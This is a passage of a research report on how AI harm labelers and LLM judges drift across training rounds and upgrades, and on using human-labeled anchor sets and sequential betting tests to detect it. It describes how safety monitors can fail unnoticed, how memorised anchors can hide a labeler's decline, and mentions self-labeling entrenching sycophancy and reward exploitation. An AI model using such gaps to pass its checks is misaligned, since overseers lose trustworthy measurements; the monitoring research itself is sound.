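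The two studies' results are easier to reconcile if we treat refusing harmful requests as a trait. Roe and colleagues found that traits often fade over rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues describe a "catastrophic forgetting" of risk awareness in one of their agents. A model that trains on coding tasks gets little practice at refusing. Neither study tests this explanation, but it suggests that a labeler may get worse either by learning from its own mistakes or by losing a skill that its training no longer exercises. The second could happen even if every training label were correct.

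*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) covers a setup closer to a labeling loop. In its 482 runs, models generated their own training labels by one of five methods, including self-rewarding. The models had flaws such as sycophancy or a tendency to exploit the reward. As the title indicates, such training can entrench a flaw. That is compatible with the results on persistent traits, because a flaw can become entrenched without growing, which would correspond to a g close to 1 in the simple model above.

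The combined evidence gives reason to worry about repeated preference training of the same model and about long training on tasks unrelated to safety, but it doesn't support a general rule that errors multiply whenever models train on AI output. It is unknown how far these two concerns apply to harm labelers.

### The nearest studies of harm

*SURE* (2026) describes repeated cycles of safety training. In each cycle, the developer scores several answers to a prompt, trains the model on the best answer and on pairs of answers with different scores, and checks the new model on a separate test set. People are meant to correct a smaller share of the data each cycle. The test set measures whether the model's answers become safer, but not whether the scores still match human judgment. Checking the scores against human judgment becomes more important as people correct less of the data.

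*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures harmful answers from eight commercial and open models in two phases of testing. Between the phases, attack success rates rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These figures measure the models' answers, and a model can give more harmful answers without becoming worse at recognizing harm. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training on AI labels, because developers change many things between releases.

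The human labels needed for a proper test already exist. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses 1,360 answers from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of responses to forbidden requests. Five people rated each answer, and 290 answers were harmful by the median rating. The paper measures how well two AI raters agree with these labels. Kappa was 0.809 for Jev, the rater the paper introduces, and 0.811 for StrongREJECT's own scorer, which uses GPT-4o-mini.

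The two raters nevertheless disagreed on 116 answers, or 8.5% of the set. People sided with Jev on 57 of them and with the other rater on 59. The disagreement rate is close to the 8% flip rate assumed in the earlier sample-size calculations. At that rate, 1,360 anchors would be enough to detect a change of about 2 points in overall agreement. If 8% of the labels on the 290 harmful answers also flipped, those answers alone could be enough to detect a change of about 4.7 points in the share of harms that the labeler misses.

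No one appears to have tested successive labelers in a training loop on such a set. The set's answers come from four older models, and its public labels could leak into training data. But a developer that already trains on AI harm labels could run each saved labeler on these answers without collecting new human labels.

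## What happens to the labels when one AI labeler replaces another?

The same answers can receive different labels after a provider updates a labeler or a developer replaces it, even without a training loop. One well-documented case involving harm is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

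### The same texts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent old texts through Perspective a second time. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. According to the original scores, from before September 2020, 21,744 openings were toxic, meaning that they scored above 0.5. In February 2023, only 11,676 were. About 10,000 openings had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way, although their wording was the same. (The paper puts the fall at 49%, but its counts give 46%.)

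The team also examined HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. HELM had scored each model's answers when that model joined, so its toxicity ranking of 37 models mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, the team re-scored the stored answers. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, since a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

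A developer who trains on batches from both the old and new labelers creates the same kind of mixture. Some of the differences between labels in the training data will then come from the change of labeler.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmarks like HELM to keep a control set of texts, which is an anchor set without human labels, and to re-score it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the benchmark should re-score every model.

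### What re-scoring can't show without human labels

A control set shows that the labeler has changed, by how much and on which texts, but not whether the new labels are better.

Some of Perspective's changes look like corrections. Its score fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for a sentence opening about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang, and from 0.78 to 0.02 for a question about developing an internet-connected product. It rose from 0.11 to 0.89 for an opening with an obscene insult. But these are among the most extreme changes in the collection, and calling them corrections already requires a human label.

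For the rest, we can only limit how much the update could have changed accuracy. About 10% of the openings changed label. Since there are only two labels, one version was right about each of these openings and the other was wrong. The update could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by up to about 10 points.

A few human labels would narrow this range considerably. Suppose people label a random 100 of the changed openings and side with the new version on 80 of them. Accuracy would then have risen by about 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. This is an efficient way to compare two labelers, but finding mistakes that both make requires human labels on texts where they agree.

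Shared mistakes are especially hard to notice when researchers use the same tool for training and evaluation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Some trained models on Perspective's labels and then evaluated those models with Perspective, so the models scored well when they repeated its mistakes.

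Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare later classifiers with it. They recommend the archive only as a historical reference and advise using human labels for new evaluations where possible. A new classifier can match the archive closely and still be wrong about harm, because a match shows only that it resembles Perspective.

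### A safety classifier can fail without losing confidence

A labeler can also break even if its own weights stay the same. Some safety classifiers are small programs that take a language model's embedding of a text as input. An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the text. When a developer updates the language model, the embeddings change, and the old classifier may no longer work on them.

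In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on public comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. They then perturbed the embeddings of the test comments to imitate an update. Before the change, the classifiers scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 85–90% of the time. Afterward, they did so about half the time, no better than chance. Yet their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of their wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8.

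This happens because the classifier calculates its confidence by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight and adding up the results. A total above zero means "toxic", and the further the total is from zero, the higher the confidence. A random disturbance can push the total well onto the wrong side of zero, so the classifier can be confident in a wrong label.

The disturbances were artificial, and the paper lists the size of real shifts among its open questions. The disturbances may also have been much larger than the paper suggests. It puts the point of failure at a turn of roughly one degree in the embedding's direction, but its formula for random noise implies a turn of about 31 degrees. The formula adds an independent error of about 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the combined error has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with the embedding's length of 1.

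The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary updates break classifiers, but better evidence that average confidence is a poor way to detect a failing one. Sahoo and colleagues recommend checking the classifier on labeled examples with every model update. A team can do this by running its anchors through both the updated model and the classifier.

### A shifted scale, a changed order or lost distinctions

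If the anchors do reveal a change, the right repair depends on its form. Zhang and Yang distinguish three failures with a simple model of how a judge scores an item x:

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) contains the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, and w contains the weight of each criterion. The constant b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g converts the total into a score. Replacing the judge can change w, b or g.

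If only b changes, the scale has shifted. Every item moves in the same direction, and the items keep their order. A team can recalibrate by using the anchors to match each old score to a new one. A harm-labeling team could also move the cutoff above which an answer counts as harmful.

A new labeler that weights the same factors differently can change how answers rank. Suppose a harm labeler averages severity and likelihood, each on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer with severity 8 and likelihood 2 scores 5, and so does an answer with 5 for both. If the next labeler puts 70% of the weight on likelihood, the first answer drops to 3.8 while the second stays at 5. Because both answers had the same old score, no formula can produce the new scores from the old ones alone. The team has to score the old items again with the new labeler or keep the old labeler.

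The third failure is a loss of distinctions, which happens when g becomes nearly flat. Items that used to get different scores now get the same one. Recalibration can't recover the lost differences, so the team should not use the new labeler, at least with that prompt.

### What three upgrades did

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep fixed. The models scored machine-learning research proposals rather than harmful answers. The proposals came from conference submissions whose reviewers had rated their soundness and noted defects. Of the 48 anchors, 12 were clean, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. Another 300 proposals formed a pool for checking whether the anchors were representative, though the main pool results for Qwen and Gemma come from 220 of them.

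The gaps in this table are in standard deviations of the scores. Zhang and Yang subtract the new score from the old one, so a positive gap means the new judge is stricter.

| Upgrade | Gap on anchors | Gap on pool | Main failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | Shifted scale | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | Changed order | Score again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | Lost distinctions | Don't use |

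Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool. Gemma became stricter on the anchors, but its gap on the pool was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral's average also became more lenient, but more importantly, 93% of its pool scores were the same value.

The results don't fit the common expectation that newer judges are harsher. They also count against the idea that the gaps arise because the newer version knows more. Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal, which closed only about 0.06 standard deviations of the gap, an effect that could be chance. Irrelevant facts in the same format closed at least as much of the gap. The lists mostly left out the proposals' defects, so the test doesn't rule out that expert evidence would help.

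Qwen is the clearest example of a shifted scale, but correcting it worked only partly. A straight-line correction fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen pool proposals typically removed about three-quarters or more of the average gap. However, a correction fitted to the whole pool still removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another. The upgrade also changed which proposals were in the top 30%, by about 12 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did. The correction could be acceptable to a team that needs only a correct average, but anyone training on individual labels would still be using many that the new judge would not give.

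Gemma's average gap on the pool is small because large movements in opposite directions partly cancel out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. This helps explain how the anchors and the pool can show different gaps. A set with half its proposals from the lowest third and a quarter from each of the others would show an average gap of about +0.24, more than twice the pool's figure, even with the same judge.

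Correcting Gemma's scores with a straight line fitted to 24 anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The old version had given every anchor between 6 and 8 points, too narrow a range to show how its other scores should change.

But a changed order is not necessarily worse. The new Gemma separated clean anchors from flawed ones much better than the old version did, and its scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five judges' scores did, though its labels are still incompatible with the old ones. A safety team could use human labels on the anchors to see which order is closer to people's judgments, then relabel its older batches before mixing them with new ones.

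Only the new Mistral's final scores collapsed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when it listed defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its scores. On code review, the same model became much more lenient, but its scores didn't collapse. A team therefore has to test a new labeler with the exact prompt and kind of material it will use. We can't tell from these results whether the same upgrades would make a harm labeler stricter or more lenient.

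### Why the average can look normal

An average reveals a shifted scale but may not reveal the other two failures. Missed harms and false flags can offset each other in the total, and a changed order can leave even the number of missed harms the same. For example, a new labeler might miss ten dangerous medical answers that its predecessor caught, but catch ten threats that its predecessor missed. Separate results for each kind of harm would reveal this change.

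When a new judge loses distinctions that the old one made, calibration can still appear successful. Zhang and Yang fitted several rules for predicting the new judge's score from the old one. The best rule for Mistral was off by only 0.06 points on average, compared with 0.81 for Qwen, because Mistral had collapsed to giving nearly always the same score. Raw agreement can also make a collapsed harm labeler, such as one that marks everything harmless, look better than it is.

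Many harm labelers return only "harmful" or "harmless". If the new labeler differs from the old one only in where it draws that line, every changed label moves in the same direction. If labels change in both directions by more than the usual noise between runs, the new labeler probably ranks the answers' harmfulness differently. Flagging harmful and harmless anchors at nearly the same rate suggests that the labeler can't tell them apart. Giving most answers the same label isn't a warning in itself, because a good labeler will call about 90% of answers harmless if 90% are harmless.

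Perspective's scores mostly shifted downward. However, the football club and the insult swapped places in the ranking, so no recalibration that kept the old order could have reproduced the new scores.

### A test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before it scores anything important, which they estimate takes about 200 calls to the models. The test has three steps, in this order:

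1. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the judge barely separates clean anchors from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If the old and new judges' rankings differ more than two runs of either judge do, score everything again or keep the old judge.
3. If the two judges disagree about acceptance on more than 10% of anchors, recalibrate.

They set the thresholds after seeing data from the three upgrades and then tried them on two pairs of commercial models. Each trial used 288 calls, because both judges scored all 48 anchors three times. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42. Both differences were large enough to require recalibration under the thresholds.

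Zhang and Yang also scored 220 pool proposals for the GPT pair. The results supported the diagnosis but showed a larger change than the anchors had. The gap between the judges was 0.73 standard deviations on the pool, and they disagreed about acceptance on 33% of proposals, compared with 12.5% of anchors. Recalibrating with the anchors cut the disagreement on proposals to 19%. Zhang and Yang didn't run a pool check for DeepSeek.

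The trials largely didn't test the second step, because the thresholds fixed in advance covered only the first and third. Under that step, the researchers would have had to rescore everything for the GPT pair, because the two judges' rankings agreed at 0.85 (1 means the same order), below the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs of each judge. Qwen would also have failed the second step, although Zhang and Yang treat it mainly as a case for recalibration. The test looks useful for spotting a collapsed judge, but it doesn't yet show when recalibration is enough.

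Zhang and Yang suggest that about 24 anchors are enough for a judge that hasn't collapsed, if the set includes both clean and flawed items. For Qwen and Gemma, sets of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time, though the full set's diagnosis could itself be wrong. When the result was close to the 10% line, as for the GPT pair, smaller sets matched the full one only about 70% of the time, and Zhang and Yang recommend a pool check for such results. A safety team looking for a small rise in missed harms still needs hundreds of anchors.

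### Newer judges and newer answers

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also gives reason to doubt that upgrades reliably help. It compares judges with recorded labels on four datasets, which again concern the quality of answers rather than harm. The researchers ran 18 tests between neighboring models within two series: four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. After correcting for the number of tests, only two changes were significant, both between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. On another dataset, even the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%).

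Neighboring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points, but they may still have judged differently. If 10% of verdicts flipped between two releases, 419 comparisons could reliably detect only changes of about 4.3 points or more, even before correcting for multiple tests.

These studies had old and new judges score the same items. In practice, the answers being judged often change too. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger models. On mathematics, every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points, and the retrained judges did about as well on older answers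 as the judges they replaced.

Singh and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, so their results may not carry over to harm labels. The newer models were also stronger, and the judges may have struggled because the mistakes were subtler. But if harm labelers behave the same way, anchors made only of old answers will show almost no difference between a labeler and its retrained successor, even when the successor is much better at labeling the current chatbot's answers.

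## Can anchors tell a changed labeler from a changed input stream?

If an AI labeler flagged 10% of last month's answers as harmful and flags 14% of this month's, the chatbot may be giving worse answers, users may be making riskier requests, or the labeler may have become stricter. The developer should fix the chatbot in the first case and the labeler in the last. Ordinary monitoring rarely shows which explanation is right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that tracked changes in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. Most monitoring relies on indirect measures.

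Li built his anchor method to separate these explanations. In his example, a company has an AI judge score its chatbot's answers and raises an alarm when the scores fall. He attributes the fall either to the "system", meaning the new answers really are worse, or to the "judge".

### Mixing anchors into the stream

Li's design runs two monitors in parallel. In the main one, a cheap judge scores every new answer and a stronger judge scores a random share of them (30% in the version he recommends). The monitor combines the two sets of scores, much as prediction-powered inference does, and raises an alarm if quality on any topic falls clearly below its starting level.

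For the second monitor, the team has the strong judge rescore a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth answer. The judge receives the anchor in a separate request, so its score can't depend on what users have been asking. Harder questions can lower only the scores on new answers, while a stricter judge lowers the scores on both new answers and anchors.

This reasoning holds only if the labeler carries nothing over from one item to the next. If its prompt includes examples from recent traffic, for instance, a change in the traffic can also change how it labels the anchors.

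### A bet against "no change"

Let y be the judge's score for an anchor and h the frozen human label, both between 0 and 1. Li rescales the gap between them so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

A value of 0.5 means the judge matched the human label. On a quality scale, a lower value means the judge was harsher than people, and a higher value means it was more lenient. Before monitoring starts, the team averages g over the whole anchor set to get a baseline, q. The "no change" hypothesis is that the expected value of g for the next anchor is still q, regardless of the results on earlier anchors.

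To test it, Li uses a betting game that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed for averages of bounded quantities. The team starts with one unit of play money. Before each anchor score arrives, it chooses a stake λ, using only earlier results. If it is betting that the judge has become harsher, it then multiplies its money by

1 + λ(q − g).

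The money grows when the gap is below the baseline and shrinks when the gap is above it. If the judge hasn't changed, q − g averages zero, so the expected multiplier is 1 and no way of choosing stakes makes a profit on average. The running product of the multipliers measures the evidence that the judge has changed.

For example, a judge using a single rating scale with a baseline of 0.50 might become harsher, so that every anchor now gives 0.42. Because the rescaling halves all gaps, this is a drop of 0.16 in the judge's original score. With a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.08, so the evidence first passes an alarm threshold of 20 at the 39th anchor, when it reaches 20.1. The alarm comes 195 new answers after the change if there is one anchor for every five new answers, or 780 if there is one for every twenty.

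With a stake of 2, the test would need only 21 anchors. But real gaps vary, and a single anchor with g = 1 would multiply the money by zero, so the test could never raise an alarm afterward. Li therefore sets the stake from the earlier gaps, staking more when they have consistently gone in one direction.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If many players start a fair game with one unit each and can't go into debt, their average stays at one unit. If more than 5% of them reached 20 units and then stopped, their holdings alone would bring the average above one. So the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5%. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, so the team can check the evidence after every anchor and stop at any time.

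An ordinary 5% significance test is valid only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that checking such a test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result pushes the false-alarm rate well above 5%. It adds that tests that allow checking at any time have somewhat less statistical power.

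Li tests several rating scales and bets in both directions on each, so he needs a higher threshold, which is 2R/α for R scales and a total false-alarm rate of α. He allows 10%, so the threshold for five scales is 100. The judge in the example would then cross the threshold after 60 anchors instead of 39.

### Which alarm to believe

A stricter judge also lowers the scores on new answers, so it can set off the main alarm. Li's rule for deciding between the two explanations has a waiting period, the guard window, of W items:

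- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for the next W items, the verdict is "system".

Suppose the judge has become stricter, the main alarm comes at item 700, and the anchors don't reach their threshold until item 900. A window of 300 items is long enough for the team to conclude correctly that the judge has changed. With a window of 50, the team wrongly concludes at item 750 that the chatbot has become worse, and may start repairing a system that doesn't need it.

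Too few anchor scores produce the same mistake. Li simulated a judge whose scores fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a window of 50. With 200 anchors and one re-scored at every fifth item, the verdict was correctly "judge" in all 60 runs on his first dataset. With 50 anchors and one re-scored at every twentieth item, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 48 of the 60. Detecting the change from the anchors took about 420 items instead of 120. By then, the main monitor had usually raised its alarm and the window had closed.

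A longer window reduces such mistakes but delays every correct "system" verdict. It doesn't push the rate of false "judge" verdicts above its limit, because the anchor test's false-alarm limit holds however long the test runs.

The two verdicts therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The chance of a "judge" verdict when the judge hasn't changed is at most 10%, but there is no such limit on "system" verdicts when it has, as the 48 wrong runs show. The paper's conclusion states a limit on how often a change in the judge produces a "system" verdict, but its proofs establish one only for "judge" verdicts when the system changed. A "system" verdict means only that the anchors had not revealed a change in the judge by the deadline. When both have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", and the team has to repair the judge before it can find out what happened to the chatbot.

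### Two real changes of judge

Li's first dataset, HelpSteer2, contains chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The second, TL;DR, contains rated summaries of Reddit posts. He took 1,498 items from each and stored one set of scores for each version of the judge. He then built simulated streams of 1,200 items from these scores, with the change at item 300.

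The first real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was 0.02 to 0.07 more lenient on most scales.

| Anchors in the set | Re-scored at | Change detected, HelpSteer2 | Change detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

Even in the best setting, detection took a median of about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The 100% may also be slightly too high, because Li gives 97% for the same setting in a later comparison of methods. This suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the judge had changed.

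The settings in the table differ in both set size and re-scoring frequency, and frequency probably matters more. Each draw re-scores one anchor regardless of set size, so the three settings supplied about 45, 112 and 180 anchor scores after the change. In a separate test with the stricter prompt described below, Li kept the set at 200 anchors and varied only the frequency. Re-scoring at every fifth item instead of every twentieth cut the delay from 830 items to 430. A larger set still helps because its average is less likely to depend on a few unusual anchors.

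This change could not have produced a wrong "system" verdict, because the new judge gave higher scores and the main monitor reacts only to falling quality. In safety labeling, though, a lenient labeler is more worrying than a strict one, because it makes new answers look safer and can hide a real rise in harm. The anchors may then be the only warning.

For a harder test of attribution, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. Most ratings fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. Li ran 120 streams per dataset, and in half of them the chatbot's answers or the summaries also got worse.

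| Guard window | Wrong "system" verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Wrong "system" verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The remaining verdicts were all "judge". The abstract gives the perfect result as 240 out of 240, but the paper's table has 120 runs. The larger shift on TL;DR was easier to attribute because the anchors revealed it sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370.

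Li also tried two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first was an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score on a moving window of recent scores. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. The second was Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, which Li tuned on 60 streams without a change. Its false-alarm rate on HelpSteer2 was 8%, but it caught the more lenient Gemini in only 8% of runs.

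### How far the results reach

These are good results for the two changes Li tried, but the 60 runs in each setting all reuse the same stored scores rather than testing 60 different changes. They show how much the outcome depends on which items and anchors are drawn, but not how well the method would work with other judges. Li worked alone, and the human labels he used rate general quality, not harm. The method also assumes that those labels remain a valid reference.

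Using stored scores made one part of the test easier than it would be in practice, because an unchanged judge always returned the same score for the same anchor and the baseline therefore had no error. A live judge's scores vary between runs, so a baseline from a single run contains chance error. A test with no end date will eventually detect that error as a change. Averaging several runs reduces this risk.

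Li's statistic also works differently on harm labels. If 1 means harmful and 0 harmless, g is 0 for a missed harm, 0.5 for a match and 1 for a false flag. In the earlier example with 400 anchors, missed harms rose from 10 to 30 while false flags fell from 30 to 10, and agreement stayed at 90%. The average of g falls from 0.525 to 0.475, so the betting test can detect a change that agreement misses. But if missed harms rise from 10 to 20 and false flags from 30 to 40, the average stays at 0.525 and the evidence does not tend to grow, even though the labeler is worse.

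An anchor set without human labels would show the same average shift. The human labels h are frozen, so they cancel when the team compares today's average gap with the baseline, leaving only the change in the labeler's own average score. Subtracting h can still speed up the test by making the gaps less variable, and it lets the team see whether the labeler has moved toward people's judgments or away from them.

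Separate tests on harmful and harmless anchors remove the blind spot. Suppose the labeler originally misses 10% of harmful anchors and the team tests for a rise to 30%. The team multiplies its evidence score by 3 for each miss and by 7/9 for each harm caught. If the miss rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score has no expected growth. If the miss rate is 30%, the score typically passes the threshold of 20 after 20 to 25 harmful anchors. Adding a similar test for false flags would require raising both thresholds to 40 to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

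Li's anchor test pools all topics, so a change confined to one kind of harm is harder to detect. If the judge in the first worked example had become harsher on only a tenth of the anchors, the test would need about 390 anchor scores instead of 39. Testing each kind of harm separately would avoid this dilution but require a larger anchor set.

### From a stream to training rounds

In a training loop, developers usually replace the labeler only between batches. They know when each replacement happens, so they can run the full anchor set through the new labeler before it labels its first batch, and they don't need a guard window.

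*LLM Judges as Raters* tests a routine of this kind on student essays. Upgrading the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have lowered the scores of an unchanged group of essays by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, which a school could easily mistake for a decline in its students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points. Detecting a change took less work than correcting for it. Re-scoring 20 essays with both versions caught four of the five upgrades in the study at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

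A developer who has kept the old labeler can also run it on the new batch to separate the two causes of a change in the flagged share. Suppose the old labeler flagged 10% of the old batch and the new labeler flags 14% of the new one. If the old labeler flags 13% of the new batch, 3 of the 4 extra percentage points come from the different answers in that batch and 1 comes from the change of labeler. This comparison needs no human labels, but the developer still needs the anchors to find out whether the new labeler's extra flags are right.

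Li's hypothesis of "no change" is the wrong one to test, because developers retrain a labeler in order to change it. With enough anchors, his test would raise an alarm at almost every round, even when the labeler had improved. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) instead tests whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Its method raises an alarm only if a cautious lower estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the original one by more than that tolerance.

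One experiment used altered images of handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the three alterations, only shifting the digits consistently set off the alarm, although it looks the least harmful to a person. The method needs correct labels for new data, though these can arrive late or in batches. Because it tests new data, it responds to changed inputs as well as to a changed model. The same kind of test on frozen anchors would respond only to changes in the labeler.

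The bet on missed harms is easy to adapt so that it ignores small changes. If the team will accept a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%, it bets against 15% instead, multiplying its evidence by 2 for each miss and by 14/17 for each harm caught. On average, the evidence then stays level if the true miss rate is 15% and shrinks if it is lower. Ignoring small changes means the test needs more harmful anchors, about 45 instead of 20 to 25 if the true miss rate is 30%.

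When the data keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began, and so does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). This doesn't suit training rounds, because the average rises slowly when a worse labeler takes over. If a labeler misses 10% of harms for ten rounds and its successors miss 20%, the average doesn't exceed 15% until the eleventh bad round. A team should therefore test each labeler separately.

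### Evidence from the same anchors, round after round

*Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023) shows that evidence can be multiplied from one round to the next when each batch brings new observations. But re-scoring the same anchors in every round isn't the same as collecting new ones. If the third labeler mislabels an anchor, the fourth will probably mislabel it too, because it learned from the third's labels, and multiplying would count one mistake twice.

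The team can avoid the problem by dividing the false-alarm allowance among the rounds. For ten planned rounds, it can compare each labeler with the round-zero labeler using McNemar's test at the 0.5% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5% even though the rounds share their anchors. If the program has no planned end, each round's allowance has to be smaller than the last. One schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe would give the first round about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, so a change in a late round would have to be much larger than one in an early round to set off the alarm.

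A team with enough human labels could instead use a new batch of anchors in each round and safely multiply the evidence across rounds. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) suggests a precaution for this case, which is in effect to risk only half of the accumulated evidence on each batch, so that one misleading batch can't erase more than half of it.

Even with fresh anchors, a test can be slow to detect a late change, because its evidence can shrink during a long period without change and then has to recover. *E-detectors* (2022) addresses this by starting a new betting test at every step and keeping the old ones running. This gives a weaker guarantee because false alarms will eventually occur, but if the team starts a new 5% test each round, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 rounds. That seems acceptable if an alarm leads to an extra review of the labels, but less so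 if it automatically halts training.

None of these tests can distinguish an intended change from an unintended one. Before retraining, the developer should list the anchors whose labels should change, such as those on medical advice if the medical advice rule was revised, and test the rest separately. If the labeler then also becomes more lenient about threats, the developer will know that the revision doesn't explain it.

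## How can a labeler score well on the anchors without labeling well?

A team checks anchors to learn how the labeler treats the answers that nobody checks, which works only if the labeler treats both alike. It may treat them differently if anchors, or close copies of them, have entered its training data, which is called leakage. A labeler that has learned an anchor's label can repeat it without recognizing the anchor as a test, the way a crowd worker might recognize a gold question. Even without leakage, a developer can make the anchor scores misleading by using them to choose the labeler's prompt or settings.

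### How leakage hides a decline

Suppose a labeler agrees with people on 90% of all answers, and retraining lowers this to 84%. But the retraining data included 40% of the anchors with their human labels, and the new labeler has memorized them. Its measured agreement is

0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 84% = 90.4%.

The team records a slight improvement. In general, if the labeler has memorized a share m of the anchors and its true agreement with the human labels is A, its measured agreement is m + (1 − m)A. Memorizing 37.5% of the anchors would have exactly hidden the six-point fall from 90% to 84%. Memorizing one anchor in six is enough to hide a fall from 90% to 88%.

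The timing of the leak also matters. If the first labeler had already memorized the same 40%, measured agreement would fall from 94% to 90.4%, so the team would still see a drop, though smaller than the real one. The memorized anchors would be useless for detecting drift, and a set of 500 would work like a set of 300.

Training on the anchors can make them less useful for detecting drift, even if their human labels are left out. If a team mixes anchors into the stream of answers, as Li does, and the developer's software collects everything the labeler has judged into the next training batch, the anchors go in with the labeler's own verdicts. The next labeler learns to repeat those verdicts, right or wrong. If it memorizes all of them, agreement stays at 90% and no anchor changes label, however much the labeler's verdicts on other answers have changed.

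Li's argument that only a change in the judge can change the anchor results still holds in all these cases. But memorizing the anchors is also a change in the judge, and its effect on the results can cancel out the effect of the drift the team is looking for.

### How anchors get into training data

The simplest way is to have trained on the anchors, which can happen when they come from a public dataset. Li took some of his anchors from one such dataset, HelpSteer2. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) included 7,221 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 in the training data for their reward models. A team that used one of those models to label Li's anchors would have to check whether any anchor was among those pairs.

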